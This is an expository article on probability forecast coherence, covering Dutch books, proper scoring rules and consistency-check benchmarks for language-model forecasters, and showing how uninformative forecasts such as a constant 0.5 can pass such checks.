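# Uninformative forecasts that pass coherence tests, and how to evaluate forecasters so that they fail

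## What a coherent forecast is, and how one can say nothing

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement whose truth is not yet known, such as 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow or 0.3 that a bill will pass this year. The laws of probability limit which numbers can be assigned together. For example, someone who gives rain 0.8 cannot also give dry weather 0.4, because the two must sum to 1. But a forecaster can obey these laws and still convey nothing about what will happen.

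A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question can pass several coherence tests. It gives 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, which add up to 1 as they should but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Rewording the question doesn't change its answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents an automatic test of self-consistency and names three of its ten checks that such a forecaster would pass. The forecaster also passes some of the others. It fails only on certain combinations of questions, for instance when three candidates run for one office and each gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

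A forecast is empty if it does not distinguish between questions that will turn out differently. Empty forecasts do the most damage where evaluators judge a forecaster by how consistent its answers are with each other. Evaluators of AI systems often do this because the outcomes are still years away.

### Events, worlds and coherence

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the example of two events, Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup and Argentina surviving the group stage. An event is something that either happens or does not. Two events allow four combinations of yes and no, but a team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage, so only three are possible. Argentina wins the cup, survives the group stage but does not win the cup, or is eliminated in the group stage. Each of these is a world, meaning one complete, logically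 possible combination of answers to all the questions asked.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent when at least one probability distribution over the worlds yields every number in the set. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to Argentina winning the tournament and 0.7 to it surviving the group. These forecasts are coherent because a distribution can assign 0.5 to the world where Argentina wins, 0.2 to the one where it survives the group without winning, and 0.3 to the one where it goes out in the group. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 would be incoherent because Argentina survives the group in every world where it wins, so the probability of survival must be at least 0.5.

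Coherence also has a geometric description, which *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Each world can be written as a list of ones and zeros, here (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where the first number shows whether the win happens. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. Plotted, they fill a triangle that contains (0.5, 0.7) but not (0.5, 0.4).

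The forecaster that always answers 0.5 lands on the triangle's edge, so it is coherent on these two questions. The only distribution that fits its answers puts 0.5 on the win, 0.5 on the early exit and nothing in between, which makes Argentina certain to take the cup if it gets out of its group. Hardly anyone would believe that of any team, but a forecast can be coherent without being plausible. Coherence also depends on which questions the evaluator asks. If the evaluator adds a third, whether Argentina will survive the group without winning the cup, the forecaster becomes incoherent, because it answers 0.5 again and its other two answers leave that event a probability of 0. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that, on their measure, extra questions can raise a forecaster's incoherence but never lower it.

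### De Finetti's theorem

Each stated probability can serve as the price of a bet. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 0.4 probability of surviving the group must then be ready to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if Argentina survives. A bettor chooses which tickets to trade, how many, and whether to buy or sell each one. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that leaves the bettor with a gain in every world. De Finetti's best-known result on coherence is that the probabilities given to a finite list of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

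With 0.5 for the win and 0.4 for survival, the bettor buys a survival ticket for 40 cents and sells a winner's ticket for 50, gaining 10 cents. If Argentina wins, she collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on the other. If it survives without winning, she collects a dollar and owes nothing. If it goes home early, neither ticket pays. She therefore gains at least 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 5 cents per dollar of face value, and no other set of bets guarantees her more per dollar. This largest guaranteed gain is the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar prove that it equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single number. Here the nearest coherent forecast gives 0.45 for both, a change of 0.05 each.

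Language models make mistakes of this kind. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in one band, 0.3833 to the next band up, and 0.8167 to the return landing in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor could have locked in a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

The theorem is useful because it is an *if and only if*. We can look for a Dutch book using only the stated numbers and the logical relations among the events, without knowing which events happened. If no Dutch book exists, some probability distribution matches the numbers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases its case for testing AI systems this way on that equivalence. The idea of a sure loss goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch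 Book Arguments*. De Finetti introduced the word "coherent" in this sense in 1937, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that anyone who obeys the probability axioms is safe from a Dutch book.

Philosophers have long argued about what the threat of a sure loss proves, since a person can refuse to bet or never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit her. This dispute matters little for evaluating forecasters. Nobody trades against the language models that Andrews and Sarkar studied, and they use the profit only to measure how far a set of answers is from coherence. They add that the measure describes the answers, which may or may not reflect anything one would call the model's beliefs.

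### Base rates and proper scoring rules

Coherence tests check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Judging those answers against what happened requires outcomes and a standard for what counts as a good answer.

The simplest standard is the base rate, the frequency of "yes" in a group of comparable questions. If 3 of the last 10 bills of some type became law, the base rate is 0.3, and 0.3 is a reasonable forecast for the eleventh bill from someone who knows nothing else about it.

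The Brier score is the usual way to score forecasts once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 for something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, and a forecast of 0.9 for something that does happen scores 0.01, so the Brier score for the two together is 0.185.

Squaring the difference gives a forecaster a reason to announce the probability it believes. If it believes an event has probability *p* and announces *x*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*². This is smallest at *x* = *p*, and any other announcement adds exactly (*x* − *p*)². Predd and colleagues work through a belief of 0.6, for which announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24 and announcing 0.65 gives 0.2425. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can optimize its expected score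 only by stating the probability it believes. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Under that rule, the same forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it announces 0.6 and 0.47 if it announces 0.65, and the penalty keeps falling until the announcement reaches 1.

Predd and colleagues prove that, for every continuous proper scoring rule, any incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent forecast in every world. They also prove that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every world. Their example, like the Argentina pair, has a narrower event inside a wider one. An incoherent forecast gives the narrower event 0.95 and the wider one 0.55, and a coherent forecast gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The summed squared errors are 0.205 for the incoherent forecast and 0.17 for the coherent one if both events happen, 1.105 and 0.37 if only the wider one does,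 and 1.205 and 1.17 if neither does. A coherent forecast may still score much worse than many others in the world that actually occurs.

### Why evaluators measure coherence

The obvious way to evaluate a forecaster is to ask it about future events, wait, and score its answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) regard this as the gold standard but concede that it can take months or years, which is too long to compare new models as they come out. Researchers therefore often use pastcasting, also known as backtesting, in which they ask about events that have already happened and try to limit the model to information available at some earlier date.

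But later knowledge gets in, partly through the choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2021 had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025 because the answer is known by then. A model that has the current date can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been known until 2026, when the Queen would have turned 100. Search engines also leak later knowledge. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, pages on the city's Institute of Virology ranked near the top, which they attribute to the pandemic that followed.

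Training data are harder to check. A version of GPT-4o gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, but when its instructions put the cutoff in November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November of that year. The researchers note that the model may have guessed, because the press had already discussed a November visit in October. Even so, as they argue, someone who sees a good pastcasting score often cannot tell how much of it comes from forecasting.

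Consistency checks avoid all of this because they need no outcomes. Their use for AI systems whose answers nobody can check goes back to Fluri and colleagues in 2023. People cannot check a superhuman chess engine's individual judgements, but anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling rights leaves the position exactly as good as it was. Fluri and colleagues found positions where such a change moved the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points. They applied the same reasoning to forecasts. If a model gives Argentina a higher probability of winning the cup than of leaving its group, at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, and we can know this before the tournament is played. GPT-4 and its predecessor often failed such checks, and some of their forecasts implied that sporting records would get worse over time.

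Later work has applied the method to questions that nobody can score for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on events that will be decided in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead would fall in a given range. They could report average arbitrage profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080 per unit staked without waiting for those days. One can also question a model about topics with no useful past record, such as pandemics before 2020.

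Fluri and colleagues warned that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs", referring to rare errors that a random search would miss. But when a forecaster always answers 0.5, there is no error to find on many checks, however long the search, because it gives every question the same answer.

### Five forecasters

Suppose there are 1,000 logically unrelated questions, 400 of which turn out "yes". Using the evidence available beforehand, a careful reader can sort them into two halves of 500. In the half where "yes" looks likely, 350 turn out "yes", and in the other half, 50 do. Four forecasters answer all 1,000 questions.

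| Forecaster | Answer on the likely half (350 of 500 "yes") | Answer on the unlikely half (50 of 500 "yes") | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Base-rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | How often "yes" occurs overall |
| Informed | 0.7 | 0.1 | Which half a question belongs to, and how often "yes" occurs in each |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.02 | Which half a question belongs to |

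The constant-half forecaster gives 0.5 to every question and to its negation, whatever the wording or logical form, so its forecasts do not even reflect that "no" is the more common answer. The base-rate forecaster gives a question 0.4 and its negation 0.6. It uses the overall frequency of "yes" answers but no information about individual questions. Both are uninformative for the same reason, which is that neither gives higher probabilities to questions that will come true than to those that will not.

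The informed forecaster does separate them, but imperfectly, since it still gives 0.7 to 150 questions that turn out "no". Its frequencies are right, however, which is as much as anyone could ask given its evidence. The overconfident forecaster has the same evidence and sorts the questions identically, but it exaggerates, and its probabilities imply 485 "yes" answers when there are 400. Whether it is better or worse than a forecaster that knows only the base rate depends on how the score treats this exaggeration, which is a calibration error.

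Unlike these four, the equal-worlds forecaster starts from the worlds. It gives every world the same probability and derives all its answers from that, so it is coherent on any list of questions. On the 1,000 questions it always answers 0.5, as the constant-half forecaster does, and the two differ only when questions are logically connected. For the Argentina pair, which has three worlds, it gives the win 1/3 and survival 2/3, which looks like a sensible opinion about football. Adding the question of whether Argentina will reach the final makes four worlds, so the win drops to 1/4 and survival rises to 3/4. The forecasts change without any new information about the team, because they depend only on which combinations of answers are possible.

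A forecast of 0.5 can still be the best one available. For the next toss of a fair coin, any other number scores worse on average under a proper scoring rule. After the coin lands, 0.5 is uninformative compared with what someone who has seen the result could say, but it remains the best forecast for everyone who hasn't. The same applies to the base rate. If the 1,000 questions had been tosses of a bent coin that comes up "yes" four times in ten, no evidence could have sorted them into a likely half and an unlikely half, and 0.4 on every question would have been the best forecast given what could be known. It is a poor forecast for the questions as described only because someone could have used the evidence to tell the halves apart.

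## Which empty forecasts pass which coherence checks

The consistency benchmark of Paleka and colleagues uses small groups of questions, called tuples, whose answers must fit together in a known way. The researchers take single questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold or generate them from news articles, and a language model combines these into new questions. One tuple asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy before 2028, and whether both will happen. The forecaster answers each question in a separate query, so it never sees the whole tuple.

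### The ten checks

Each check is an equation or inequality that a coherent forecaster's answers satisfy. In the table below, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to a statement P. "Q given P" is the question of how likely Q is if P happens, and it is void if P does not happen. The equal-worlds column assumes that P, Q and R are logically unrelated, so every combination of true and false is possible. The last column shows a forecaster that answers every question with the base rate of 0.4.

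| Check | Condition | Constant-half | Equal-worlds | 0.4 whatever the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | pass: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | pass: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | fail: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| PARAPHRASE | F(P) = F(P reworded) | pass: 0.5 = 0.5 | pass: 0.5 = 0.5 | pass: 0.4 = 0.4 |
| CONSEQUENCE | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | pass: 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass: "P and Q" implies P, 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | pass: 0.4 ≤ 0.4 |
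| ANDOR | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | pass: 1 = 1 | pass: 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 | pass: 0.8 = 0.8 |
| AND | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | pass: 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass: 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | pass: 0 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.4 |
| OR | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and at most 1 | pass: 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | pass: 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 | pass: 0.4 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.8 |
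| BUT | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | fail: 0.5 against 1 | pass: 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 | fail: 0.4 against 0.8 |
| COND | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | fail: 0.25 against 0.5 | pass: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | fail: 0.16 against 0.4 |
| CONDCOND | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | fail: 0.125 against 0.5 | pass: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | fail: 0.064 against 0.4 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | pass: 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | pass: 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | pass: 0.4 = 0.16 + 0.24 |

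The constant-half forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, but no single joint distribution over P and Q is consistent with all seven passes. On ANDOR it gives 0.5 to both "P and Q" and "P or Q", which is coherent only if P and Q always happen together or not at all. On EXPEVIDENCE it gives P the same probability whether or not Q happens, which is coherent only if P and Q are independent. It can pass both because each check only requires a distribution that fits one tuple, so P and Q can be the same event in one tuple and independent in the next. It fails COND because each COND tuple includes both "P and Q" and "Q given P".

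Any forecaster that gives every question the same number passes PARAPHRASE, CONSEQUENCE, ANDOR, AND, OR and EXPEVIDENCE. Of the other four checks, NEGATION requires that number to be 0.5, BUT requires 0, and COND and CONDCOND each require 0 or 1. So a forecaster that always answers 0 passes nine of the ten checks, failing only NEGATION, while one that always answers 0.5 passes seven.

The base-rate forecaster of the running example avoids that failure because it gives 0.4 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If it also gives 0.4 to compound questions such as "P and Q" and "Q but not P", it fails BUT, COND and CONDCOND, as the constant-half forecaster does. If it treats the parts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, it gives 0.16 to "P and Q", 0.24 to "Q but not P" and 0.64 to "P or Q", and passes all ten checks. This requires recognizing the words "and", "or" and "not" in a question,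 but no information about the events.

### Profit against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues do not require the equations to hold exactly. They argue that an election model should not be discarded because of noise, such as giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They therefore measure the size of a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. If the forecaster traded at fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the same trades and make unlimited profit. They therefore treat the forecaster as a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades.

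The market maker uses a logarithmic rule. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from *a* to *b* receives ln(*b*/*a*) if the statement is true and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it is false, so she gains by moving the price towards the truth and loses by moving it away. She can reset every price in a tuple at once, and her total gain depends on which world occurs. The violation is the largest gain she can guarantee in every world. A forecaster fails a check when the violation reaches 0.01, which is roughly the violation for a forecaster that gives a claim probability 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

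For NEGATION, the violation is exactly −2 ln(√(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(not P))). A forecaster who has seen that 35% of past questions came out "yes" might give 0.35 to both a claim and its negation. The bettor's best response is to raise both prices to 0.5. She then gains ln(0.5/0.35), or 0.357, on the true statement and loses 0.262 on the false one. Her profit is about 0.094 whichever one is true, more than nine times the threshold. With 0.4 for both, as in the table, the profit falls to 0.041. It drops below the threshold only when the repeated number is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

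The COND tuple has three worlds, because P and Q can both happen, P can happen without Q, or P can fail to happen, which voids the question about Q given P. Against the constant-half forecaster, the bettor raises P from 0.5 to 0.577, raises "Q given P" to 0.634 and lowers "P and Q" to 0.366, which is the product of the other two prices. Her gains and losses are:

| World | From P | From "Q given P" | From "P and Q" | Total |
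|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both happen | +0.144 | +0.237 | −0.312 | 0.069 |
| P happens without Q | +0.144 | −0.312 | +0.237 | 0.069 |
| P does not happen | −0.168 | void | +0.237 | 0.069 |

The total is the same in each row because her best prices give her the same result in every world. The same reasoning applied to CONDCOND gives a violation of about 0.185.

The violation on the BUT check is about 0.17. Either P happens, Q happens without P, or neither happens. The bettor lowers the prices of P and "Q but not P" to 1/3 each and raises "P or Q" to 2/3. In each of the three cases, two of these moves are in the right direction and earn 0.288 each, while the third loses 0.405. Her new prices assign 1/3 to each case, which removes the incoherence without adding any information about P or Q.

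The constant-half forecaster, which always answers 0.5, has an average violation of about 0.042 over the ten checks, and it fails on 30% of tuples if each check contributes equally many. Paleka and colleagues report a violation of 0.06 for o1-mini, an OpenAI model that they describe as one of the best reasoning models up to then, and it failed on close to half of its tuples. The constant-half forecaster would have scored better than o1-mini on both measures, and the equal-worlds forecaster would have scored zero.

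Some constant answers also pass because their violations are below the threshold. A forecaster that answers 0.01 to everything has violations of about 0.002 on BUT, 0.008 on COND and just under 0.01 on CONDCOND, so it passes nine checks. But its violation on NEGATION is about 3.2, more than 300 times the threshold. Ranking forecasters by the number of checks passed would put it above the constant-half forecaster, but ranking them by average violation would put it far below.

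The benchmark's second measure, which the researchers call frequentist, compares the error in a forecaster's answers with the error expected from a forecaster that estimates each probability from how often the event occurs in 400 simulated worlds. A score of 0.129 or more counts as a violation. The constant-half forecaster scores about 0.58 on BUT and 0.41 on COND, so it fails both checks under this measure too. The equal-worlds forecaster still passes, because its answers satisfy each equation exactly.

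### One linear program for a whole set of answers

A tuple contains at most four questions, but Andrews and Sarkar test all the answers on a set of events together. They keep the bettor's prices fixed and use a linear program to find the arbitrage profit per unit staked. If the bettor prices a claim and its negation at 0.35 each, an arbitrageur can buy half a ticket on each for 0.35 in total and collect 0.5 whatever happens, for a profit of 0.15.

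The nearest coherent answers in that example are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.15 from the stated answer. The bettor's largest guaranteed gain always equals this distance. Her guaranteed gain is what she receives if an opponent picks the world that is worst for her after she places her bets. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over worlds instead changes nothing, since an average of payoffs cannot be lower than the lowest of them. By a minimax theorem, her largest guaranteed gain is the same if the opponent commits to a distribution first and she replies. Her best reply is to put her whole stake on the event whose stated probability differs most from the opponent's, and her expected gain is the size of that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, which is the coherent forecast nearest to the stated one. *Understanding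 as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the same short proof and traces the result to statisticians and logicians who published versions of it from 2002 onwards.

The linear program and the logarithmic market rank some errors differently. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation add up to 1.1, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, so the linear program gives 0.05 for each pair. The logarithmic market gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because an error near 0 or 1 changes the odds more. Paleka and colleagues count this as an advantage of their market measure. For empty forecasts, the difference in what each measure covers matters more. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* describes the market measure as yielding a value per tuple, while the linear program yields one for every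 event in the set at once.

Andrews and Sarkar's main panel concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days. The edges −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible values into four bins. Apart from the impossible event and the certain one, the bins define 14 events: 4 single bins, 6 pairs and 4 groups of three. Andrews and Sarkar ask for the probability of each event in a separate session.

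The constant-half forecaster gives 0.5 to each of the four bins, although exactly one of them will occur. The bettor sells a quarter of a ticket on each bin, collects 0.5 in total and pays out 0.25, keeping 0.25 per unit staked. She cannot do better, because a forecast of 0.25 for each bin, 0.5 for each pair and 0.75 for each group of three is coherent and never differs from 0.5 by more than 0.25. Her average profit against the 15 language models in the study ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, so a constant 0.5 would have come last on this panel, although it would have beaten o1-mini on the ten checks.

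The difference comes from how many answers the bettor can combine. If she may bet on only two events, she cannot guarantee a profit against the constant-half forecaster. With three events she can guarantee 1/6, for example by selling two bins and buying the pair that they form, which is the BUT check again. With four she can guarantee 1/4. Dragonevskiy proves that the guaranteed profit never falls as a bettor is allowed to combine more statements, and that it reaches the full arbitrage profit when she may combine them all. The work of checking combinations of a fixed size grows manageably with the number of statements, but deciding whether a whole set is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The stock panels are small enough to check completely, with 4 worlds for one day and 256 for four days.

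Adding days makes the constant-half forecaster look even worse. For each of the four bins, the two-day panel includes the events that the return lands there on both days, on the first day only, and on the second day only. The bettor can sell an eighth of a ticket on each of the four "both days" events and a sixteenth on each of the other eight. She collects 0.5 and pays out 0.125 whichever bins occur, so her profit is 0.375.

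### Empty forecasts with no arbitrage profit

The equal-worlds forecaster incurs no loss on the same panel because its probabilities, 0.25 for a bin, 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a group of three, all come from one distribution. Yet they describe stock returns badly. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 34% would fall in each of the two inner bins and about 16% in each of the outer ones. The forecaster also gives the same answers whatever the 60 past returns in the question look like.

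A forecaster that is certain of one arbitrary outcome loses nothing either. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who assigns probability 1 to all stock prices rising by exactly 150%. On the panel, this person answers 1 to the seven events that include the top bin and 0 to the other seven. The answers would stay coherent on any further events, because putting all the probability on one outcome is a valid probability distribution. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a model that had memorized the actual outcome would have an arbitrage profit of zero. The measure therefore gives the same perfect score to a forecaster who knows the outcome and to one who is certain of an outcome picked at random.

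More sophisticated consistency tests cannot separate these forecasters. Andrews stresses that the linear program tests everything coherence implies about the answers already collected, so a model that passes it cannot fail any other coherence test on the same data. Asking more questions helps only if the forecaster's new answers depart from the distribution behind its old ones. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) notes that the same limitation applies to bounds on calibration error derived from incoherence.

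### Which worlds count as equal

The equal-worlds forecaster has a different kind of weakness. Its answers can change when the evaluator adds a logically connected question, as with the Argentina questions. If asked only about P, it answers 1/2. If the evaluator adds a question Q that implies P, there are three possible worlds: both are true, only P is true, or neither is true. P is true in two of the three, so the forecaster now gives it 2/3.

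Adding a question R that is logically unrelated to P doesn't change P's probability, because each of the two original worlds splits into one where R is true and one where it is false, and P keeps half of the total. This is why the equal-worlds forecaster gives each bin 0.25 on both the one-day and the four-day stock panels. But if the evaluator splits the top bin, for instance at a return of 2 standard deviations, each of the five bins gets 0.2, and the probability of a return above 1 standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

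Philosophers and computer scientists know the problem from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. If one knows only which worlds are possible, they all get the same probability. *Measure Selection* (2013) distinguishes two demands on such a rule. Maximum entropy meets the first, language independence, because its answers don't depend on which unmentioned propositions the vocabulary contains. It fails the second, representation independence, because its answers can change when one replaces a proposition with an equivalent combination of new ones. For example, A has probability 1/2 when it is the only proposition, but 3/4 when one replaces it with "A1 or A2", which is true in three of the four possible worlds.

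Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives examples in which neither description of the problem looks wrong. Someone knows that half of all birds fly and wants the probability that some unspecified thing is a bird. If the basic propositions are "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", it gives 2/3, for the same reason that P did above. In another example, the probability that an object is colorful is 1/2 when "colorful" is a basic proposition, and 7/8 when it means "red, blue or green" and each color is a basic proposition.

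Halpern and Koller prove that any procedure that gives the same answer under every redescription of the possibilities, and also ignores irrelevant information, can draw essentially only the conclusions that follow by logic. For an event about which nothing is known, such a procedure can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. They conclude that the choice of language carries a good deal of information, and they construct procedures whose answers stay the same under a limited class of redescriptions. An evaluator can therefore attribute a forecaster's probabilities to the question list if they follow the number of ways the list divides up the possibilities.

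### Checks that compare different question lists

Evaluators can use this dependence to catch some equal-worlds forecasters. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test language models on groups of related questions, first in separate chats and then in a single chat. They regard the single chat as the weaker test because it only checks whether a model stays coherent within one context. One of their starting questions is whether *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* will get 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes.

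Suppose an equal-worlds forecaster makes a new list of worlds for each chat, based on the questions in that chat. Asked only whether a value will be at least 95%, it answers 1/2. Asked about both 95% and 90%, it lists three worlds (at least 95%, from 90% up to 95%, and below 90%) and answers 1/3 and 2/3. If the chat also includes 80%, it answers 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The answers within each chat are coherent, so the forecaster passes checks that only compare answers from the same chat.

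The same question has received probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in different chats. A bettor can buy half a ticket at 1/4, sell half a ticket at 1/2 and keep 0.125 whatever the reviewers think of the film. The market measure also detects the change in P from 1/2 to 2/3, giving a violation of about 0.029, nearly three times the threshold, if the two answers are treated as a PARAPHRASE pair. To find such errors, the evaluator has to put one question into several lists that divide the possibilities differently and compare the answers.

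Putting the whole list in one query removes this difficulty. Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When they put all 14 stock questions into one query, the model's arbitrage profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. This suggests that the model can reconcile its answers within a single query. But an equal-worlds forecaster that recomputes its worlds for each query would pass the same test with a profit of exactly zero.

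Comparing answers across lists of thresholds doesn't catch an empty forecaster that fixes the possible outcomes and their probabilities in advance. For example, a forecaster could assume that any film's score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and give each of the 101 possibilities the same probability. For every film, it would then answer 6/101, or about 0.06, for a score of at least 95, and 11/101, or about 0.11, for at least 90. These answers don't change between chats or with the other thresholds in the list, so a bettor who compares them can't find an inconsistency to profit from.

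## What a good coherence score does and does not show

The forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over 101 possible film scores passes every check because all its answers come from one probability distribution. Any other distribution would pass too, even one unrelated to films. A good coherence score therefore cannot prove that a forecaster knows anything. It could still be evidence of knowledge if the forecasters people build tend to become coherent by learning about the world. Several studies have found that more coherent language models and more coherent people also forecast better.

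### Why more questions don't help

In every possible world, the true answers satisfy every check. The truth values of a claim and its negation (1 for true, 0 for false) add up to 1, and a claim is never true when something it implies is false. If several lists of answers satisfy conditions like these, so does any weighted average of the lists. A forecaster can therefore pass all these checks by picking any probability distribution over the worlds and answering each question with the total probability of the worlds where the answer is "yes". The averaging argument does not cover COND, CONDCOND and EXPEVIDENCE, which multiply probabilities, but the forecaster also satisfies them if it answers "Q given P" with its probability that P and Q are both true, divided by its probability for P.

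Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the worlds. For the Argentina questions it was a triangle. When an evaluator adds a question, some worlds split in two, one where the new answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". The forecaster can divide the probability of a split world between the two parts in any proportion without changing its earlier answers. It can do this for every added question, so adding more questions never forces a contradiction.

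Logical connections between questions limit which answers are coherent. On the one-day stock panel, all 14 answers depend on four bin probabilities that add up to 1. Once a forecaster has chosen three of these probabilities, coherence fixes the other eleven answers, but it hardly restricts the choice of those three. The 1,000 questions of the running example have no logical connections, so any thousand numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent. A forecaster could give 0.1 to the likely half and 0.7 to the unlikely half, and its arbitrage profit would still be zero. Its Brier score would be 0.51, about twice as bad as the constant-half forecaster's 0.25.

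Proper scoring rules cannot rank two coherent forecasters without outcomes either. The theorem of Predd and colleagues implies that if two coherent forecasts differ, each scores better than the other for some possible outcomes. On a question from the likely half, for example, the informed forecaster gives 0.7 and the base-rate forecaster gives 0.4. If the answer is "yes", their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36. If it is "no", they are 0.49 and 0.16. To prefer the first forecast, we would already have to know that "yes" is likely. Andrews lists "Coherence is not enough" first among the limitations of his method, because the probabilities behind a set of coherent answers could be arbitrary.

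### Losing information without losing coherence

Forecasts can also be partly uninformative. Suppose one forecaster has information F, such as a folder of news articles, and derives all its answers from one distribution P. A second forecaster uses the same distribution but has read only some of the articles, so it has less information, G. Its probability for an event A, P(A|G), is the average of the probabilities P(A|F) that the first forecaster would give across the cases G leaves open. Averages of coherent forecasts are coherent, so the second forecaster passes every check that the first one passes.

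What it loses in Brier score is easy to derive. Let Y be 1 if A happens and 0 if not, and write *f* for P(A|F) and *g* for P(A|G). Since Y − *g* = (Y − *f*) + (*f* − *g*), squaring gives

(Y − *g*)² = (Y − *f*)² + (*f* − *g*)² + 2(Y − *f*)(*f* − *g*).

For anyone who knows F, both *f* and *g* are fixed numbers, and Y equals *f* on average. The last term therefore averages zero, which leaves

E[(Y − *g*)²] = E[(Y − *f*)²] + E[(*f* − *g*)²].

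The less informed forecaster's extra loss equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts. In the running example, the informed forecaster's 0.7 and 0.1 each differ by 0.3 from the base-rate forecaster's 0.4, so the base-rate forecaster should score 0.09 worse. Scoring them directly confirms this. The informed forecaster gets 0.21 on the likely half and 0.09 on the unlikely half, an average of 0.15, while the base-rate forecaster gets 0.24.

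A forecaster could also fall between these two, looking at the evidence for only a share *s* of the questions and answering 0.4 on the rest. Its expected Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09*s*, which is 0.195 if it looks at the evidence for half of the questions and 0.231 if it does so for a tenth. Its arbitrage profit is zero for every value of *s*, as long as it derives its answers to negations and compound questions from the same distribution.

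The derivation assumes that the stated probabilities are right given the information behind them. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, call such forecasts ideal and prove the same ordering for every proper scoring rule. More information never makes the expected score of an ideal forecast worse, and the score stays the same only if the forecast does. This may not hold for real forecasters, who can misread what they learn.

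Holzmann and Eulert studied a similar problem in banking. Value at risk is a level that a portfolio's losses should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. The usual check is to count how often losses exceeded it. Correctly specified models pass this test whether they use only the long-run distribution of losses or also recent market conditions, but a suitable scoring function gives the better-informed model a better score on average.

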